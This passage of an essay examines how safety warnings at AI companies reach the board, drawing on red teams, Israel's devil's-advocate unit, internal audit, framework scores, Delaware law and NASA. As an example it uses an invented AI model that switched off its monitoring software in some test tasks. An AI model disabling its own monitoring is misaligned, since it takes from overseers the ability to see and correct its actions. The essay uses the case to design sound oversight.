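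American officials did use a red team in 2011, when they thought they had found Osama bin Laden in a house in Pakistan. Analysts from the National Counterterrorism Center reviewed the evidence, and some put the chance that he was there as low as 40%, well below the estimates of the CIA analysts who had built the case. President Obama concluded that the odds were about 50-50 and ordered the raid anyway. Bin Laden was in the house, so the more confident analysts were closer to the truth. But the red team still helped Obama, because he knew how uncertain the evidence was when he made the decision and could plan for the possibility that bin Laden wasn't there.

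### Rival advocates and a neutral manager

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a more demanding arrangement, which he called multiple advocacy. Officials who really hold rival views argue in front of the president, instead of one person pretending to disagree. A neutral manager, the "custodian", makes sure each side gets a fair hearing.

George thought this would work only if the rivals had roughly equal information, staff, influence and skill in argument, because otherwise the strongest department would win. The president would also have to take part, and there would have to be enough time for a proper debate. If one side is weak, the manager should strengthen it, for example by giving it more analysts or bringing in an outsider to make its case. A manager who has his own policy to promote can't do this fairly.

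George Ball, a senior State Department official under President Johnson, lacked this support when he sincerely opposed sending more troops to Vietnam. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that colleagues turned Ball into the official devil's advocate. They regularly invited him to speak, he felt that he had done his duty, they felt that they had listened, and the war kept growing. Ball's warnings did reach Johnson, who overruled them, and Johnson's advisers made that easier by treating sincere dissent as a performance.

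Multiple advocacy is difficult to test because few governments have tried it in full. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested one part of it by telling each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate. These groups brought up more unshared facts than groups in ordinary discussions did, but according to Nicholson and colleagues their decisions were no better. George wanted advocates who believed in their case, so the experiment doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a company can't get the benefits just by assigning people sides to argue.

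The larger practical problem at an AI company is giving both sides equal resources. Those who want to release a model may have hundreds of engineers, sales forecasts and a date that the chief executive has already announced, while those who want to delay it may have a few researchers and an unfinished test. By George's standard, the manager would have to give the researchers more staff and time before the debate began.

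### Israel's devil's advocates and October 2023

Israel has the longest experience of appointed dissent in intelligence. The devil's-advocate unit it created after the 1973 war is known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems likely". In 2007 Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, wrote that the unit had experienced officers and could send its papers directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers. In principle, this gave it better access than most red teams have.

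On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. In November the *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's roughly 40-page plan more than a year before the attack. Israeli officials called it "Jericho Wall". In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas had just held an exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She objected, and other colleagues recalled the mistakes of 1973. Young women soldiers who watched the border on cameras had also reported unusual training near the fence, and later said their superiors hadn't taken them seriously.

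According to Israeli press reports, the head of the devil's-advocate unit also gave warnings in the weeks before the attack and disputed the view that Hamas wanted to avoid a war. The military hasn't published the written warnings, so it is unclear how specific they were or who read them.

The best official evidence comes from the military's own inquiries, published in February 2025. They found that commanders thought Hamas was deterred and could raid Israel at only a few points, and that officers considered the captured plan unrealistic. At the end of 2025, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry into the attack with powers like the Agranat Commission's.

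The colonel received the analyst's full warning and rejected it, which made his superiors less likely to treat it as urgent. The warning was therefore partly overruled and partly filtered. This resembles what reportedly happened to the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring.

It is harder to explain why the devil's-advocate unit didn't change the assessment. One likely reason is that its readers knew it was supposed to disagree. If 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerous and a devil's advocate objects to all 100, her objection to any one system leaves the chance that it is dangerous at 20%. The chief executive can learn only from the facts she presents, and may be too busy to read them. The sincere analyst could cite a specific exercise, but she was junior and her warning went through the division whose judgement she was questioning.

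Israel created the unit to prevent this kind of surprise, and it did not. But one failure can't show that the unit was useless over five decades. To judge that, researchers would have to count how often it corrected an assessment, and most of those cases are secret.

### A dissenter without access, time or power

An AI company could appoint someone to argue against each release. How much she could achieve is easiest to see in the example of the three advisers:

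| What the dissenter has time and permission to do | Reasons to release | Reasons to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Read the common briefing | 4 | 0 |
| Also interview one adviser | 4 | 2 |
| Also interview two advisers | 4 | 4 |
| Also interview all three | 4 | 6 |

With only the briefing, the appointed dissenter can usefully ask whether the four reasons to release are sound, but she can't discover the six reasons to delay by arguing well. If she runs out of time after the first interview, she may do harm, because the chief executive can tell the board that someone looked for objections and found only two weak ones. She needs to start well before the launch date and to have the right to question staff and read test results without going through the managers who want the release.

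Even if she finds all six, the company may still go ahead if she can't delay the release, because there is no time left to check what she found. OpenAI's well-being council had a similar problem when it objected to erotica in ChatGPT after Altman had already announced it. A temporary hold would be enough. A company could let her delay a release for a week, or until the chief executive has answered her objections in writing and sent the objections and the reply to the board. Limiting how often she can do this would encourage her to save it for serious cases.

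Even then, the chief executive could overrule her, and sometimes he would be right. But he would have to make that decision knowing the facts, and the directors could check his reasons.

Anthropic's internal reviewers are closer to this than a lone devil's advocate is, because they may sincerely disagree with the draft Risk Report and because the board sees their criticism. However, the board usually sees it only after the decision.

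## Which reporting lines reach a board without passing through the chief executive?

Directors can hear an objection before the chief executive makes a decision if an employee works for them rather than for the chief executive. Internal auditors have this position at most listed companies. They check whether the company's controls work and report to the board, usually through a committee of non-executive directors.

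*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that outside directors need internal auditors' help because they work part-time and rely on executives for information. Executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear. Internal auditors are at the company every day and can look for themselves.

### The three lines of defence

Internal audit belongs to a system called the three lines of defence, which is especially common in banking. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would do each job at an AI company. Take the invented model that switched off its monitoring software in six of two hundred tasks:

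1. The first line is everyone who builds and tests the model, from the researcher to the executive in charge of research. They have to find the risk, reduce it and report it.
2. The second line is the company's risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff. They advise the researchers and challenge them, for example by asking whether two hundred tasks were enough. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board.
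3. The third line is internal audit. The auditors compare the raw results with what the directors read, and ask why nobody repeated the test. The head of audit reports to the board.

The chief risk officer might tell the directors that the risk is low. The head of audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment, perhaps adding that it relies on one test.

Unlike researchers and risk managers, who work for the chief executive, internal auditors can report to the board without his approval. But if he can dismiss the head of audit, she has much the same reason to soften bad news as anyone else. Schuett cites research in which internal auditors teamed up with managers instead of monitoring them. Directors would be wise to appoint the head of audit themselves, set her pay and meet her without executives in the room.

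Schuett thinks the system could expose dangers that two teams each assume the other is handling. It could also reveal safety methods that seem sound but don't work, which he considers one of the best arguments for it. But he also takes seriously the criticism that risk managers may lack the skill to challenge researchers and may not realise that they see only what the researchers choose to show them. Several layers of checking can also make everyone feel safe, because each group expects another to catch the problem.

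### How well does internal audit work?

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the three-lines system said their organisation used it, but Schuett found no good study of whether the system reduces risk. Internal audit alone has slightly more evidence. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers whose units had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than managers whose units hadn't. This evidence is weak because it relies on perceptions and a small sample.

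Throughout its sales scandal, Wells Fargo had an internal audit department with a direct reporting line to the board. But the board's inquiry found that the auditors had generally rated the bank's controls on sales abuses as effective and hadn't tried to find out why the abuses kept happening.

Audits are also better at finding a habit than a single suppressed warning. Suppose a safety team writes 50 test reports in a year, and the auditors pick ten at random to compare with the raw results:

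| Reports that managers softened, out of 50 | Chance that the auditors pick at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 92% |

If a manager softens one crucial result, the auditors will probably miss it. They would do better to check every report behind a major release and sample the rest. A researcher whose result was rewritten by a manager knows which report to check, so it makes sense that Schuett also wants internal audit to be a contact point for whistleblowers.

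### Setting up an audit team at an AI company

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examined what auditors should check, who should employ them, how often they should work and what they should see. They divided the possible subjects of an audit into three:

| What the auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost |
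|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the test for dangerous abilities measure them properly? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Does the monitoring software raise alarms that staff act on? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits deal most directly with filtering, and they are cheap because they consist mostly of interviews and reading documents. But they can miss failures that don't appear in the documents. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written policies in 2017 but left known security flaws unrepaired, which hackers then exploited. An auditor who had read only the policies might have concluded that Equifax was managing its risks well.

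Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit on the company's own staff who brings in outside specialists as needed. Staff auditors know how the company works and can handle secrets safely, but outsiders may see the arrangement as "marking one's own homework". An outside firm looks more independent, but it has to learn the company from scratch, and the company has to trust it with sensitive material. A young company can start with an outside firm and move the work in-house later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

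Gomez and colleagues concede that the proposal has drawbacks. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. A company could move its own safety researchers into the audit team, but they might audit controls they had recently helped design. Every audit also takes up the time of safety staff, who have to give interviews and find documents.

Access is probably the hardest problem. Without reading logs or interviewing staff, an auditor can only confirm that the rules exist. But letting an auditor copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) gives thieves one more person to target. Companies can limit that risk with supervised rooms and temporary access. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research time-limited access to two models' private reasoning.

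### What companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the rulebooks for severe risks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% if it didn't mention a practice, 25% for partial coverage, 50% for moderate coverage and 75% for substantial detail. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises. One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the scores.

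Four of the criteria bear on how warnings reach a board:

| Company | People designated to challenge management | System for reporting risk to senior management and the board | Central risk function | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
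| Microsoft | 0% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, so readers should treat its scores with a bit more caution.

Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 75% for reporting, but both routes ran through management. Anthropic's safety reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board. OpenAI's went to its Safety Advisory Group, and the company's leaders could make decisions without it. OpenAI scored 90% on a separate criterion for its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports from management and have a decision reversed.

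A company may follow a practice that its framework doesn't mention. Google DeepMind scored only 10% on internal audit, yet Schuett noted in 2022 that its parent company, Alphabet, had an internal audit function, as the big technology companies all seemed to. He added that such teams often neglect the risks AI poses to society, so it is unclear whether Alphabet's auditors look at Google DeepMind's safety tests. A company may also fail to do what it has promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the document describing its test results, although it had committed to sharing them.

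Several frameworks have also changed since the study. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026 and revised again by July. Its board now receives internal criticism of each Risk Report, so Anthropic might score higher on challenge today. OpenAI has published an additional framework and has been rewriting its main one.

Google DeepMind's framework became vaguer about who reviews safety decisions while the study was under way. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review them, but the September version mentions only an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from it who would hear a warning.

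California's SB 53 may encourage this kind of vagueness. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating that framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by not promising internal audits.

### The duty of directors in Delaware

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to have a system for reporting serious problems to them. Later rulings made directors liable if they set up no such system or consciously ignored its reports.

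Shareholders seldom won such cases, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* gave them more hope in 2019. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria bacteria. According to the shareholders, managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes recorded only favourable news about food safety. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

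In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees had no way to take safety complaints to the directors. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

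Neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. But directors of an AI company would be foolish to ignore the cases. A lawyer could easily argue that preventing catastrophic misuse is as central to Anthropic as food safety was to Blue Bell. In 2023 another Delaware judge ruled that executives have a similar duty, including a duty to report serious warning signs upwards. An executive who kept a test result that revealed a serious danger from the board might therefore be personally liable.

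The duty still gives the public little protection. Shareholders sue over harm to the company, normally after a disaster, and the successful cases have mostly involved breaches of the law. Directors also have a good defence if they set up even a mediocre reporting system and paid some attention to it. Delaware law therefore gives a board a strong reason to create a safety committee, but less reason to make sure it hears bad news.

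### Europe, the stock market and the White House

Europe's rules come closer to requiring internal audit. AI companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta has refused to. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must put someone in charge of assessing whether their handling of severe risks is adequate, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results. The assessor can be company staff or an outside firm. The board gets a second opinion on management's work only if management doesn't control the assessor.

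Now that Anthropic is a listed company, American rules also require it to have disclosure controls, which are procedures meant to ensure that the executives who decide what to publish receive the information investors need. The chief executive must certify in the company's regular financial reports that he has evaluated these controls.

In 2019, a journalist told First American, which insures property titles, that its website was exposing customers' documents. Senior executives approved a public statement without knowing that the company's own security staff had found the flaw months earlier. First American paid a fine of nearly $500,000 in 2021 for inadequate disclosure controls. A similar failure at an AI company might involve an executive telling investors that a model is secure when its testers know it is not.

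Disclosure controls mostly carry information to the chief executive, not directly to the board. Audit committees of listed companies must accept confidential complaints directly from staff, but only about accounting and auditing. A researcher who wanted to report six bad test runs to the board would need a whistleblower route or an internal auditor who covers AI safety. Anthropic will probably need more audit staff for its finances anyway, so it could add safety specialists to its existing team.

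Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a company won't be able to choose to go without one. But directors will benefit much more if the auditor gives them the full findings and not only a certificate of compliance.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can take the companies to court for breaking it. Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all scored 0% for a board risk committee in the study by Stelling and colleagues, so the accord could change quite a lot at those companies if they keep to it.

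### NASA's independent engineers

NASA has tried a stronger check than an audit. After foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing in 2003, engineers wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers stopped the effort to get them. All seven people on board died during the return to Earth.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board urged NASA to create an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its engineers would be in charge of the safety requirements and decide what counted as an anomaly, and nobody else could grant exceptions to the requirements. Before the Challenger accident, the managers of the boosters had granted exceptions and defined anomalies themselves.

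NASA set up the authority in 2005 and soon reorganised it. It faced a serious test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the next launch because more foam might come loose. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, for the same reason. The shuttle flew safely. Griffin might have been wrong, but he knew about the disagreement when he made his decision, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch.

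The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was less satisfied with the authority's independence when it examined NASA's programme for a new deep-space rocket and capsule in 2017. It found that the people with technical authority over engineering and safety also held management jobs in the programme, so they still had to worry about cost and schedule. It recommended that NASA separate the roles.

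Anthropic may have a similar problem, because its Responsible Scaling Officer both carries out the safety policy and shares the final say on releases. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the 2025 policy whether the officer's job was to make risky decisions or to check them.

We can't tell from the shuttle's later record whether the authority made flights safer. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But it had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68% chance of flying 22 missions in a row safely.

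### Skill, box-ticking and delay

Many checks for filtering need little technical knowledge. An auditor can compare the list of planned tests with the board's briefing, or find out who changed "disabled its monitoring" to "logging failures". The Wells Fargo investigators traced the deleted 1% figure through emails, without needing to be experts in banking software. A lack of technical knowledge is a serious problem for audits of models, though, and outside specialists only partly solve it because they are scarce.

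For the harder questions, Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that seem biased. They could also use early results to predict later ones, which would show how informative the tests are. An auditor who can't do this should tell the board that she checked the reporting and not the science.

Superficial compliance is harder to prevent. Schuett worries that staff will follow a safety policy only in form, because a pause would cost the company so much. Audits can be superficial too. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have confirmed the required sign-offs without assessing whether the model was safe.

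A better audit would trace a few concerns that staff raised, perhaps five from last year, including some that led to no action. The auditor would interview everyone who handled them to learn where each one stopped, whether its wording changed and whether the person who raised it got an answer.

Delay is a fair complaint about some audits. Gomez and colleagues write that major models come out roughly every 110 days, and that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. A company that held every release for such a review would be waiting about 40% to 50% of the time. But most audits don't need to delay a release. Auditors can examine the last release while researchers prepare the next one, and software can check logs continuously.

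An audit that comes after a release can't stop it. A board committee could have the power to veto a release and, before a major one, ask the head of audit whether she trusts the evidence management has given the committee. Giving the auditors the veto would be a poor solution, because they would then share responsibility for the decisions they are supposed to check.
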